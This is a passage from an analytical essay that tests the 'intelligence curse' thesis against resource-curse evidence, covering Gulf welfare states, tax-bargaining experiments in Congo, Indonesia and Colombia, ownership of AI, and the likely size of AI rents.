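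The mortality figures don't show that Oman, while providing generously for its people, was using up its oil wealth much faster than it built up other assets. Torvik's *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?* (2009) reports national savings after subtracting the oil, gas, minerals and timber that each country used up. Between 1972 and 2000 Oman's rate averaged −26.6% of national income, while Botswana's was 33%. If AI income did not run out, a welfare state funded by it could be more durable than Oman's in this one respect.

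Drago and Laine's remaining objection is that AI surveillance and autonomous drones would make revolt hopeless. In oil states, rulers who could afford more force still paid for welfare. Eibl and Hertog found that repression increased after a serious threat in every group of countries, including those where schooling and health improved, and Qaboos expanded his army and his schools together. But in Eibl and Hertog's theory, rulers share because force alone is risky, since soldiers may change sides or the fighting may spread. Rulers who no longer depended on human soldiers would have less to fear, and no oil state has ever been in that position. The history of oil therefore doesn't refute the objection, but it gives little support to what is a forecast about AI.

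### Do resource-rich countries spend less on schools and health?

If oil rulers share wealth only when they feel threatened, people in resource-rich countries should on average get less schooling and worse health care. *Natural Resources, Education and Economic Development* (Gylfason 2000), an early and influential study, found this for schooling. It measured resources by the share of a country's total wealth held in natural capital, such as land, forests and minerals. Across about 90 countries, a share 18 percentage points higher went with public education spending lower by 1% of national income. A share five points higher went with one year less of expected schooling for girls and a secondary enrollment rate ten points lower. In the oil-exporting countries of OPEC, 57% of young people attended secondary school in 1997, compared with 64% worldwide.

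Gylfason suggests that countries living on easy money may conclude that education isn't worthwhile. But the measure, natural capital's share of total wealth, has a bias, which is acknowledged in a footnote in the paper. Total wealth includes human capital, so educating people automatically lowers the natural share. Suppose a country has $100 billion in natural capital, $100 billion in buildings and machines, and $200 billion in human capital. Its natural share is 25%. If better schools raise its human capital to $300 billion, the share falls to 20%. Comparing the country before and after would then seem to show that less oil goes with more education, even though the amount of oil hasn't changed.

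Gylfason thinks the bias is not serious, because other measures of dependence, such as the share of workers in farming, fishing and mining, are also associated with slower growth. But those measures have a similar weakness, because a poor farming country with few schools has most of its workers on the land even if its government has received no rents. Chad gets up to 90% of its wealth from natural resources but has less natural wealth per person than most countries.

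In *Natural Resource Abundance and Human Capital Accumulation* (2001, published in a journal in 2006), Stijns looked at mineral wealth and rents and reached the opposite conclusion. In data on 102 countries from 1970 to 1999, countries with more mineral wealth had markedly more human capital. An extra dollar of rent led to about five cents a year of extra spending on education. By Gylfason's figures, the world was spending almost 5% of national income on education, so five cents in the dollar was roughly average. Governments apparently treated mineral money much like other money, with neither the neglect that Drago and Laine expect nor special generosity.

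Later work by Lara Cockx and Nathalie Francken again supports a curse, at least on government priorities. Their 2016 paper, *Natural resources*, followed 140 countries from 1995 to 2009 and found that governments more dependent on resources spent a smaller share of GDP on education. The effect came mainly from point-source resources, which are produced at a few sites such as oil wells and mines. An earlier version, *Is there a Natural Resource Curse on Education Spending?*, traced part of the effect to weaker accountability and part to the decline of industries that need skilled workers. AI might cause something close to that decline, and a country where fewer employers need educated staff has less economic use for schools, whoever governs it.

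Cockx and Francken (2014) found a similar pattern in health in *Extending the concept of the resource curse*. They compared each country with itself over three five-year periods, allowing for income, foreign aid and the share of old people. When natural capital's share of a country's wealth was ten percentage points higher, public health spending was lower by 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP, or about 3% to 5% of the world average of 3.7%. Less accountable government and more volatile growth together explained only about 12% of the effect.

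These are shares of GDP, and oil raises GDP. If health spending falls from 3.7% to 3.5% of GDP, the economy needs to grow by only 6% for people to get more health care than before. Eibl and Hertog make a related criticism of studies that adjust for income. These studies compare an oil state with a country that became equally rich without oil, usually through an educated workforce and a competent government. A poorer version of the same state would be a fairer comparison, but nobody can observe it. The few studies that don't adjust for income after the oil arrives tend to find that resources improve health and education.

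The same difficulty affects the evidence from Africa, which looks worst for resource-rich states. According to ECDPM's *From mines and wells to well-built minds*, children in sub-Saharan countries with oil or minerals die in infancy, suffer chronic malnutrition and miss out on school more often than children in other countries with similar incomes. That record is damning for governments that had the money to do better, but it doesn't show that the children would be healthier if their countries had never found oil or minerals.

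Spending as a share of GDP is a reasonable measure of a government's effort, and by that measure Drago and Laine's argument has some support. Their prediction that people end up destitute has much less. If AI made a country ten times richer, its government could halve the share of GDP it spends on health and still spend five times as much as before.

Endrikat (2017) found that autocracies that depend on resources spent less on education, with slight evidence that they spent more on social protection, such as pensions and benefits. They did not seem to spend relatively more on the military. The schooling formula predicts roughly this pattern for a ruler who has lost the revenue motive but kept the power motive, since a cash benefit secures people's support sooner than a school does.

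### Does slower growth make people poorer anyway?

Slow growth can also hurt a country's people, even if no one decides to neglect them. Frankel finds a statistically significant link between resource exports and poor performance across 113 countries, and puts the cumulative shortfall between 1970 and 2024 at 49%. That figure is about 0.9 percentage points a year multiplied by 54 years. With compounding, an economy that grew at 1.1% a year instead of 2% over that period would end up a little under 40% smaller.

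Erwin Bulte and Christa Brunnschweiler think economists have the cause backward, and that bad institutions make countries dependent on resources. In *The resource curse hype*, Bulte (2007) points out that Sachs and Warner's ratio of resource exports to national income measures dependence on resources rather than how much a country has. Countries with bad institutions attract little investment, grow slowly and are left with few exports besides raw materials. When Brunnschweiler and Bulte instead used World Bank estimates of resource wealth, they found that countries with more of it had faster growth and better institutions. Torvik replies that those estimates are biased the other way, because well-governed countries have searched for their minerals longer and found more of them.

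Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Torvik asked instead which countries suffer. They scored each country's institutions from 0 to 1, with 1 for the best protection of property and the least corruption, and estimated that resources change annual growth by

R × (−14.34 + 15.40 × Q)

percentage points, where R is resource exports as a fraction of GDP and Q is the institutions score. A country that exports resources worth 30% of GDP loses about 2 points a year if its institutions score 0.5, and gains about 0.3 if they score 1. The curse disappears above a score of 0.93, which 15 of the 87 countries reached. Without the African countries, the part of the formula that depends on institutions is smaller and no longer statistically significant.

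In 2016 Tomas Havranek, Roman Horvath and Ayaz Zeynalov pooled 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40% of the studies had found that resources slow growth, 40% no effect and 20% a benefit. After allowing for differences in method and for journals' preference for striking results, they found weak overall support for a growth curse. Stronger support would matter little to the AI argument, because Drago and Laine expect AI to speed up economic growth and worry about who gets the proceeds.

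### What do the Gulf monarchies do with citizens they don't need?

The Gulf monarchies come closest to not needing their citizens' work. Oil and gas bring in most of the money, and foreigners do most of the labor. Roughly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and in Qatar they hold about 95% of the jobs.

Citizens have not become destitute as a result. They get free schooling and free or heavily subsidized health care, and governments often help them with housing. Around four in five employed citizens in Kuwait and Qatar also work for the government, usually with better pay and shorter hours than private firms offer. Many of these jobs exist mainly to share out the oil money, much like the jobs in Robinson, Torvik and Verdier's model.

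Cockx and Francken (2015), in *Natural resource wealth and public social spending in the Middle East*, nonetheless see a failure to turn wealth into human development. They compare each country's rank for income with its rank on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Qatar came 1st for income and 31st on the index, Kuwait 3rd and 46th, and Oman 18th and 56th. But Qatar could not have ranked higher on the index than it did for income, and all six Gulf monarchies were in the top third of the index. The ranks suggest that their governments could have done more with the money, but that people there lived better than in most of the world.

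The quality of schooling fits the AI argument better. In the OECD's 2022 PISA tests of 15-year-olds, pupils scored 431 in mathematics in the United Arab Emirates, 414 in Qatar and 389 in Saudi Arabia, against an OECD average of 472. In the Emirates and Qatar, the children of immigrants did better than the children of citizens. Pupils' own choices probably explain some of this, since teenagers who expect comfortable government jobs have less reason to study. So the Gulf has high enrollment but weak skills, as we would expect when a state values its citizens' loyalty more than their work.

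Citizens live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed. Ruling families appoint the governments, and most of the monarchies ban political parties. Kuwait had the strongest parliament in the region until 2024, when the emir dissolved it for up to four years. That same year, Qatar abolished elections to its advisory council, three years after holding the first. Since 2024 Kuwait's government has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had gained it by marriage. This left their jobs, pensions and benefits dependent on the government's goodwill.

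Migrants are treated much worse than citizens. Under the kafala sponsorship system, a foreign worker's right to stay in the country depends on an employer. The details vary by country, and governments have relaxed some rules. In 2020, for example, Qatar began letting workers change jobs without their employer's permission. But human rights groups still report unpaid wages, confiscated passports and dangerous heat on building sites. Migrants risk deportation if they strike, and very few can ever become citizens.

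The Gulf states treat their citizens, whose work they hardly need, better than the migrants who build their cities. If states looked after people because their work produced revenue, we would expect the opposite. Part of the explanation is that other countries have already paid for the migrants' upbringing and schooling, and employers can replace anyone who leaves. But politics matters more, because rulers want their citizens' loyalty and can deport migrants who cause trouble.

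Whether other countries would follow the Gulf's example depends partly on how much income they have per person. Qatar has only a few hundred thousand citizens, so it can keep all of them comfortable with part of its gas income. Nigeria has more than 200 million people, and its oil rents come to a few hundred dollars per person at best. Even a fair Nigerian government could not have given everyone a Qatari standard of living. If AI brings in as much as Drago and Laine expect, the countries that collect the income would be more like Qatar. But as Equatorial Guinea shows, high income per person is not enough when the ruler has no reason to share it.

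The evidence therefore suggests that citizens of such countries are more likely to live comfortably without a political voice than to become destitute, at least while their rulers still fear them or voters can still remove a government. The evidence for neglect is stronger in education, because people can be well fed but poorly taught. In the Gulf, this comfort also extends only to citizens. Gulf employers needed foreign workers, though, and paid them wages, which many sent home to their families. Hundreds of millions of people live in countries that may collect no AI income. If machines did the foreign workers' jobs too, people in those countries would have neither the jobs nor any claim on the welfare states of the countries that owned the AI.

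## Does living on taxes make rulers answer to people?

Gulf rulers tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. Mahdavy and Beblawi thought the low taxes helped explain why citizens have so little say, and Drago and Laine's argument about AI depends on a similar link. Comparing oil states with other countries can't show that low taxes are part of the reason, because oil changes much more than taxes. Several researchers have tested the link directly, some by changing who pays tax and watching what people do.

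### How taxpayers get concessions

The theory starts with a ruler who needs money from people who can avoid paying. A merchant can hide income or move to another port, so the ruler may collect more by offering something in return. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien modeled this bargain in 1985 and concluded that a revenue-seeking government has the most reason to please taxpayers whose assets are easiest to move.

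Suppose a country's merchants earn $100 million a year. The king demands 40% in tax, but they hide most of their income and declare only $40 million, so he collects $16 million. If he lets them sit in a parliament that controls the budget, they agree to pay 30% and declare $90 million, so he collects $27 million. The parliament raises his revenue by $11 million a year, and he will accept it if he values full control of the budget at less than that.

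If the king then discovered oil worth $200 million a year, the parliament would still bring in an extra $11 million. Oil weakens the merchants' position only because a rich king needs the extra money less than a poor one. The theory therefore works best for rulers who are desperate for revenue, which is why war is so important in Charles Tilly's account of how European states developed. As wars became more expensive, rulers could no longer pay for them with income from their own lands and the sale of offices. They had to tax their subjects, who resisted until they got something in return.

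Bargaining over taxes mostly gave a voice to people with money. Magna Carta, which English barons forced on King John in 1215 after disputes over his taxes, barred certain levies without the kingdom's "general consent", but it gave peasants no say. Such bargaining better explains why rulers accepted parliaments of taxpayers than why everyone can now vote.

Historians also disagree about how voluntary the bargain was. Deborah Boucoyannis argues that such accounts make taxation sound too much like a contract and understate the force behind it. Causation may also run the other way. In *Building State and Citizen*, an early draft of his work on taxation, Jonathan Weigel notes that elites may extend the vote to justify raising taxes for projects they want. Taxes and voting rights would then rise together even if taxpayers had demanded nothing.

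### Guano and nitrates

One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* rejected the standard account of the resource curse and thought Norway and Congo differed in too many ways to compare usefully. Drago replied with passages from several scholars, including the sociologist Miguel Centeno, who asked in 1997 why war had not built strong states in Latin America as it had in Europe.

Centeno argued that war leads a state to tax its people only if it has no easier source of money and its economy can bear the taxes. Wars caused deficits in Latin America as they did in Europe, but with one prominent exception, Latin American governments borrowed abroad or sold access to a commodity instead of raising domestic taxes. Peru sold foreign farmers guano, seabird droppings used as fertilizer. The income allowed the government to abolish a regressive tax in 1855 and borrow heavily, and it never had to build a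 modern tax system. After conquering nitrate-rich territory from Peru and Bolivia, Chile could also expand its government without taxing its people much more. By 1900, nitrates and iodine supplied half of government revenue.

Centeno's cases are better evidence than a comparison of Norway with Congo, because they follow the same country before and after the money arrived. But they mainly show that easy money left governments with weak tax administrations, not that it made rulers unaccountable. Chile's congress defeated the president in the 1891 civil war and dominated politics for the next three decades, while nitrate revenue funded much of the government. Drago also quoted Karl, who wrote that economies and institutions shape each other. That partly concedes the reader's point, because bad institutions may then be a cause of dependence on resources as well as a result.

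### A two-dollar tax in Congo

In 2015 the Democratic Republic of Congo split up its provinces, and the provincial government in Kananga lost its diamond-rich territory. Its revenue fell by 40%, so the governor turned to a property tax that almost nobody paid. This is what the theory predicts a ruler will do after losing a rent. The government agreed to choose at random which neighborhoods it would tax first, which let Weigel test how citizens would respond.

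The main analysis in Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) covers 356 neighborhoods. In those chosen for the tax, collectors went door to door, wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked for payment. Most owners owed about $2, roughly a day's income for the median household. The share who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%.

Surveyors later invited residents of taxed and untaxed neighborhoods to town hall meetings with provincial officials. They also handed out forms for rating the government, which residents could leave in a locked box downtown.

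| | Untaxed neighborhoods | Increase from the tax campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a meeting | 17% | 4.5 points |
| Returned a form | 10% | 2.4 points |
| Did at least one | 16% | 5.0 points |
| Did both | 3.5% | 2.7 points |

The average participant gave up the equivalent of about a day's household income to take part, counting the value of their time. The effect showed no sign of fading, even though an average of eight months had passed since the tax collectors' visit.

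People whom the collectors had registered were more likely to take part, but people who paid the tax were no more likely to do so than people who didn't. Weigel thinks this pattern fits bargaining best, because people who haven't paid yet can still threaten not to. In most comments at the meetings, residents demanded better services or more say in return for future taxes. One resident complained that the government did nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?"

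However, some people took part after they had paid, when they had nothing left to withhold that year. Weigel also finds evidence that the campaign made the state look more capable, which could make it seem more worth talking to. The effect was larger in neighborhoods where the state had been less present. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because officials asked for money in every neighborhood where they registered residents. If people took part because the state had noticed them, a government that registered people to pay them a share of its AI income might get some of the same response.

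The International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) adds that this was the first time the state had asked many residents for the tax, so the result can't show whether the effect wears off as people get used to paying. That matters for rich countries, where people have long paid income tax. The experiment measured what citizens demanded but not whether the government provided it. Congo canceled national elections in 2016 and 2017, and many people disputed the official result in 2018.

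### Do people watch tax money more closely?

Taxes may also make people angrier about waste. Psychologists have found that people mind losing money they already have more than missing out on the same amount. If this applies to taxes, citizens would care more about a stolen dollar of tax than a stolen dollar of oil revenue, even if they had no plan to bargain with their rulers.

Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, tested this with 1,863 adults in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas. Canvassers visited people at home and paid them for their time. People in one group received 10,000 rupiah, about $1, and were told that the district lived mostly on central government transfers and natural resource income. People in the other group were told that taxes made up 40% of the district's revenue. They received 14,000 rupiah but had to hand back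 4,000 as a simulated tax, so everyone kept the same amount.

The tax made people five percentage points more likely to say they would monitor the district's budget. It also raised by six points the share who used a postcard to tell the district's leader that they were dissatisfied. But it did not increase the number who sent a postcard, so it mainly changed what people said. A team that reran the data for the version of the study published in 2013 reproduced seven of eight claims, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications.

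Paler also told some people in both groups that only about 30% of the budget went on programs and services for citizens. The share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed rose by 44 points, and the rise was about the same whether or not they had paid the tax. People in the taxed group also did not react more strongly in political terms to the information. People who had paid nothing still objected to waste once they knew about it, which makes it harder to argue that citizens of a state funded by AI would stop caring how it spent its money.

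Experiments in Ghana and Uganda cast more doubt on the idea that people guard tax money especially closely. In *On Revenues and Accountability*, De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018) ran the same experiment on large representative samples in both countries. They varied whether people considered revenue from taxes, oil or foreign aid, then measured whether people took steps to monitor how the government spent it. They also ran a similar experiment with more than 500 members of parliament. The title of the published version states the result: *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019).

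*Foreign aid, oil revenues, and political accountability* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports six further experiments in the two countries, which also found no difference between aid and oil. These experiments left out taxes, so they add little evidence on whether paying taxes makes people more demanding. But they suggest that citizens don't treat oil money as uniquely beyond their control.

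The 2019 article offers two reasons why tax made no difference. Much of the tax in Ghana and Uganda is value-added tax, which shops include in their prices, so people may not notice paying it. Many people also feel that oil and aid money belongs to them as much as tax money does. Lucy Martin, who worked on the 2020 experiments, had earlier found in laboratory games that players punished a misbehaving leader more readily when the money came from a tax on them. Actually taxing people probably has a stronger effect than telling them that the government's money came from taxes. If so, the kind of tax people still paid in an AI economy would matter, since a sales tax would do less than an annual bill to keep them watching the government.

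### What local governments do with the money

How well a government does its job matters more to most people than whether their neighbors send postcards. In *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, Martínez (2016) compared what Colombian municipalities did with extra property tax and with extra oil royalties.

The property tax depends on official land values, which a national agency updates on a schedule that municipalities have little power to change. An update raised a municipality's property tax revenue by about 25% on average. Oil royalties rise and fall with the world oil price, which Colombian municipalities can't influence. So neither change in revenue depended much on how well the municipality was already run.

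An extra 10,000 pesos per person in property tax, about $5 at the time, raised school enrollment by 1.4% and an index of water quality by 14%. The same amount in royalties had almost no effect on either, even though the law required municipalities to spend royalties on education, health and water until they met certain targets. Neither kind of revenue reduced infant mortality. Martínez checked whether royalties took longer to show results, but found no improvement over seven years.

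Some of the royalty money seems to have gone missing. Each extra 10,000 pesos in royalties raised the chance that the national watchdog would remove the mayor from office by half a percentage point, from an average of 8%. The mayor of Yopal bought spa treatments for city hall workers, and Arauca gave $5 million in royalties to an informal firm and lost it when the firm went bankrupt.

The evidence is weakest on how citizens respond. Extra property tax seemed to make protests about public services more likely, by one percentage point from an average of 2.8%, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from the effect of royalties. Martínez also can't tell whether taxpayers cared more about the money or knew more about it. Every homeowner can see from a higher tax bill that the town hall has more to spend, but royalties arrive without any such notice. If knowledge is what matters, publishing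 what the government earns from AI could have some of the same effect as a tax.

Brazilian oil towns show the same gap between money and results. *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) found that oil-rich municipalities reported spending much more on public services, but services and household incomes improved less than the spending implied, if at all. Blattman's *The oil curse* quotes their summary that municipal workers' houses got bigger while other residents' did not. In the 2009 version, Caselli and Michaels also linked very large oil output to more allegations of illegal activity involving mayors.

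Their study compares towns with more and less oil money, so it can't show that tax money would have done better, since a corrupt town hall might waste both. Lucie Gadenne's work on Brazil, which Martínez cites, partly makes that comparison. Municipalities that joined a program to improve tax collection built better school facilities, while larger transfers from the central government had no effect. In Norwegian municipalities, by contrast, Lars-Erik Borge and colleagues found that hydropower income made spending less efficient, but not by as much as other extra revenue did. In a country where local government already works well, resource money need not do more harm than tax money.

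### From better water to keeping a democracy

None of these experiments and local studies shows a country gaining or losing democracy because of how it raises money. People in Blora, Colombia and Brazil could already vote. Wasted royalties can make people's lives much worse without making it any harder to remove a mayor. The mayors also had no control over the national courts, auditors and prosecutors they worked under. A national government that relied on AI income would control or at least influence many of those institutions.

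Comparisons between countries measure democracy itself but are worse at identifying causes. After Haber and Menaldo challenged the link between oil and autocracy, Wilson Prichard, Paola Salardi and Paul Segal reassessed the question in 2018 with better data on government revenue. They found that greater reliance on non-tax revenue was associated with less democracy. That supports the old theory, but a country's reliance on tax can fall either because people pay less or because the government has found money elsewhere, and in oil states both usually happen.

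Ross suggested in 2004 that people respond to the price of government, meaning the taxes they pay compared with what they get in return. Paler reports that this ratio predicted democratization in Ross's comparison of countries. Suppose a government taxes each person $5,000 a year and provides services worth $4,000. People have reason to complain. If AI income then pays for services worth $20,000 while taxes stay the same, they have much less reason. On this view, a generous government could quiet demands for a say in government without cutting taxes.

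### Does it matter who pays, or whom the state needs?

Governments usually need the money that people pay in tax. Heavy taxes on a few AI companies would end that need, though people could keep paying tax and perhaps keep watching how the government spent it.

Suppose a government collects $10,000 a year from each citizen and has no other income. If half the citizens refuse to pay, it loses half its budget. Now suppose that five AI companies also pay it a total of $40,000 a year per citizen, in equal shares. Citizens pay as much as before and may feel the loss of that money just as much. But if half of them refuse to pay, the government loses only 10% of its budget, less than the 16% it would lose if a single AI company left.

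The Colombian results suggest that residents' taxes can improve services even when most of the government's budget comes from elsewhere. Martínez found that the benefits of higher property taxes were no smaller in municipalities that also received oil royalties, at least at typical royalty levels. This is encouraging for a democracy that kept taxing its people after AI took over most work, provided they still had income or property to tax. But the Colombian residents could vote, and the theory of bargaining was mainly about rulers whom nobody could vote out.

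In an autocracy, the government's other sources of income matter more. The governor in Kananga began taxing households after losing diamond revenue, and Peru's government dropped a tax once it had revenue from guano. A ruler with enough AI income could ignore a tax strike, so people's willingness to complain would help only if complaints could threaten the ruler in some other way.

Bates and Lien's theory also predicts that a government that depended on taxing private AI companies would have reason to make concessions to those companies, especially if they could credibly threaten to move. The comparison with oil states tends to hide this. The companies might ask for cheap land and electricity, weaker regulation or a say in who regulates them, none of which requires spending on schools. A government that owned the AI itself would be closer to a Gulf monarchy, because it would have no large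 taxpayer to please.

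## How far is AI like oil?

Cullen Hendrix, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, makes the best recent case that AI is like oil in a *Foreign Policy* article, *For What AI Could Do to Democracies, Look to the Petrostates* (2026). His main example is Qatar. According to a Kyunghyang Shinmun column on the article, oil and gas make up about 40% of Qatar's GDP and 80% of its government's revenue but only 2% of its employment, and most of those workers are foreigners. By these figures, oil and gas produce about 33 times as much per worker as the rest of the economy. The New York Times (2026) puts the revenue share at more than 60%, but counts only gas and gas-related exports.

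The argument applies the theory of tax bargaining, in which rulers who need people's money have to offer them a say in government. Petrostates never made this bargain, and an "AI state" could avoid it too, because AI companies employ very few people relative to their income.

Qatar is less like a state funded by AI than its small oil and gas workforce suggests, because oil and gas don't do other workers' jobs. Qatar still needs the 98% of its workers employed outside the industry, and gas money has created work for huge numbers of builders, drivers and cleaners. Labor-replacing AI would do the work as well as supply the revenue, so it could leave a government needing people much less than Qatar's does.

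### Who owns it?

In most oil states the government owns the oil, but private companies own the leading AI models. In *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010), Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal compare Russia, Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan after the Soviet Union broke up. They argue that scholars had blamed oil for the effects of state ownership, which was the norm in developing countries during the decades that most of the data cover. Their argument fits Andersen and Ross's finding that oil began to protect autocrats only after governments had nationalized it.

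When a government owns the oil company, ministers and managers can settle privately how much money changes hands, and neither side gains much from clear rules. Private domestic owners want written limits on what the government can take, and the government wants revenue it can count on, so both have a reason to agree on a stable tax system. Russia privatized much of its oil industry in the 1990s. After the financial crisis of 1998, the companies and the government negotiated a simpler tax code, and in 2004 the government began to save part of its oil revenue in a stabilization fund. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan kept their oil and gas under state control and developed much weaker rules for taxing and spending.

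If Jones Luong and Weinthal are right, private ownership makes it less likely that AI will produce rentier states. But Russia's experience is a reason not to rely on it. In 2003 the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, and a state company soon took over its main oil fields. Private ownership also didn't make Russia democratic. In the 1990s a handful of businessmen acquired oil companies cheaply through political connections, and then used their money to influence elections and the press.

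In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how AI could give private owners that kind of power on a much larger scale. In this scenario, governments want growth and fear falling behind China, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. The companies use this advantage to absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics, and become partners of the security services. They could then punish a country by cutting off software that its economy depends on. Carvalho compares this to a national strike, so the companies would gain a form of leverage that workers were losing.

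Carvalho also thinks that wealthy people would stop supporting public services. Owners of capital have always needed workers and educated people. Once AI and humanoid robots end that need, he thinks, elites will have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to back a universal basic income. This extends Drago and Laine's argument from governments to private wealth. Carvalho treats this outcome as a tail risk and does not estimate its probability. In a democracy, elites would also have to defeat voters, who outnumber them and have so far defended their pensions very well.

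So far, the gains from AI are going to a small group of private owners, who hold shares in companies not yet listed on a stock exchange. Ignazio Angeloni, writing for IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, contrasts this with Dutch natural gas, whose revenues went largely to the state. Most households own a stake in AI only through pension and investment funds, if at all, according to Mandiner. Private ownership therefore makes the forecast of governments living on rents less likely to come true and the forecast of a few powerful firms more likely.

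### How large would the rents be?

Suppose an AI system does a day's work for $5 of computing, and a person costs $200 for the same work. A company with no competitors could charge $190 and keep $185 as rent. If several rivals sold equally good systems, they would undercut one another until the price was close to $5, and the rent would almost disappear. Oil rents last because few places can produce oil as cheaply as Saudi Arabia, and exporters have often limited production to keep prices up.

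Competition that makes AI cheaper would not protect the worker. The person can keep the job by taking a 5% pay cut when the AI costs $190, but not when it costs $6. Cheap AI would benefit the businesses that use it and lower prices for their customers, but it would push wages down further than expensive AI would. It would therefore weaken the comparison with oil, but not the claim that people's work loses its value.

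There is some evidence that AI companies will struggle to keep competitors out. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, that matched the leading American systems. DeepSeek supposedly trained it for $5.58 million, which Carvalho thinks was probably less than a tenth of what American companies had spent. The release of its next model a month later convinced him that cheap advanced AI had become much more likely.

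The rents could also move to other companies instead of disappearing. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a world in which a model is easy to copy but the hardware, infrastructure and skilled people behind it are not. By Carvalho's figures, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 92% of the world's most advanced processors. Drago and Laine expect energy companies and landlords to make more money than ever, because data centers need power and land no matter how many companies sell AI.

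Wossnig's simulation holds the AI rent at about an eighth of an importing country's output. Wossnig considers this conservative, because AI's owners could charge more once it became essential, and businesses built around AI could take over more of the economy. If the rent grew with automation, it would reach about a quarter of output, or nearly half in the extreme case. Foreigners would then come to own almost all of the country's capital, compared with about 70% under the fixed rent. These figures depend on Wossnig's assumptions about pricing and are not forecasts.

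Only the extreme case would match the 40% of GDP that Qatar gets from oil and gas. Governments in rich countries collect roughly 34% of GDP in tax. The table shows what share of a budget that size a tax on the rent would fund, at a rate of 30% and at the 78% that Norway charges oil companies.

| AI rent as a share of output | Share of budget at a 30% tax | Share of budget at a 78% tax |
|---|---|---|
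| 12.5% | 11% | 29% |
| 25% | 22% | 57% |
| 50% | 44% | more than 100% |

A rich country would become a rentier state only if AI rents were large and the government took most of them. A country whose companies collected rents from the rest of the world could become one sooner. Taxes on ordinary profits from robots and data centers would also make a government less dependent on workers, even though those profits aren't rents.

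### What do oil states still need people for?

Oil states that plan for the end of oil need more of their people to work. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine note that Saudi Arabia tried to reform its treatment of women while trying to diversify its economy. Saudi women gained the right to drive in 2018, and their labor force participation rose from under 20% to over 30% in about five years. The need for workers brought women more economic freedom but no say in politics, and the government jailed several women who had campaigned for the right to drive.

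AI won't run out, so a state that depends on it for income has less reason to diversify. But the state can still lose that income if another country takes the lead in AI. Oil and gas income can also disappear long before the reserves run out. The New York Times reported that in 2026 Iranian attacks and a halt in shipping paralyzed Qatar's gas exports and stalled its efforts to build other industries. A prudent state that relied on AI would want some other income too.

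The bigger problem is that a state with labor-replacing AI could diversify its economy without employing its people. An oil state that moves into tourism or banking needs hotel managers and accountants, and has to train them or bring them in. With labor-replacing AI, a state could build new industries and automate them all. The Middle East Institute describes Gulf governments investing oil revenue in AI as a hedge against the decline of oil. If AI did most of the work in their new industries, diversifying would give them little reason to educate people.

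Even so, this difference may not change politics much, because the autocracies Baehr studied did not become much freer when their oil income fell.

Oil states still depend on soldiers, police and clerks, but AI might do those jobs too. This difference could do the most to make AI worse than oil, because a ruler would no longer need people for revenue or to stay in power. Hegemon's *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* reports a Russian minister's claim that AI could replace half of the country's officials, but argues that rulers would still depend on a small staff of engineers for the foreseeable future.

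### Would firms run out of customers?

Qatar sells its gas to Asia and Europe, so its sales don't depend on what people in Qatar can afford. The world as a whole has no foreign customers, so if companies everywhere replaced their workers, they would take wages away from the people who buy their products. This is a common objection to the intelligence curse, and it suggests that companies would have to keep people prosperous out of self-interest.

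The objection is weak because a company can't protect its own sales by paying its own staff. Henry Ford roughly doubled pay to $5 a day in 1914 because workers had been quitting in enormous numbers, and they stayed for the higher pay. According to a popular story, he did it so that his workers could afford his cars, but the raise came to more than $700 a year for a full-time worker, and a Model T sold for about $500. Even if every worker had bought a new Ford every year, the extra sales would not have covered the extra wages.

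A company that replaces its staff with AI saves their wages and loses only the small part of their spending that would have come back to it. Other companies lose the rest. Companies might all do better if they kept paying wages, but each would still gain by replacing its own workers. Only a government or some other collective arrangement could solve that problem.

Drago and Laine go further and doubt that the economy needs ordinary consumers. They point out that a state may want more control over territory, and a billionaire may want to colonize Mars or simply have more pleasure. Companies would also trade land, energy, computing power and robots among themselves. At the extreme, they think, much of the economy could run in loops that leave out human consumers.

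Suppose an economy produces $100 billion of goods a year. Workers earn $60 billion and spend it all on things like food, housing and holidays, and owners earn the other $40 billion. AI then replaces the workers, so owners receive the whole $100 billion. They spend $20 billion on themselves, pay $30 billion in tax that the government spends on research and drones, and invest $50 billion in data centers and rockets. Total spending is still $100 billion, so everything the economy produces has a buyer. Production shifts to what owners and the government want, so café chains close and the factory that made their coffee machines makes server racks instead.

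But owners might not spend the money. If they tried to save $30 billion that nobody wanted to borrow, companies would have $30 billion of unsold goods and would cut production. Wossnig's simulation can't show whether this is likely, because it is built so that investment automatically absorbs whatever households and the government don't buy. Angeloni argues that AI's returns are too concentrated to generate much demand, but he also reports strong investment in data centers, which is itself demand. The companies building data centers expect customers to pay eventually for what the machines produce, and at the moment most of those customers are businesses that serve ordinary people.

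The need for consumers doesn't guarantee that people would be looked after, because an economy that serves only owners and states is hard to rule out. But it could help during the transition, since supermarkets, airlines and phone companies depend on mass spending and would have a strong reason to lobby for income support while they were still large and influential. An oil exporter's main industry has no such interest in its neighbors' incomes. Drago and Laine expect companies to depend on ordinary consumers for only a short time, so this help might not last.

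The objection also applies more to the world as a whole than to any one country. American AI companies can sell abroad, as Qatar does, and could prosper for years while their customers at home became poorer.

### Does it help that AI is arriving in rich democracies?

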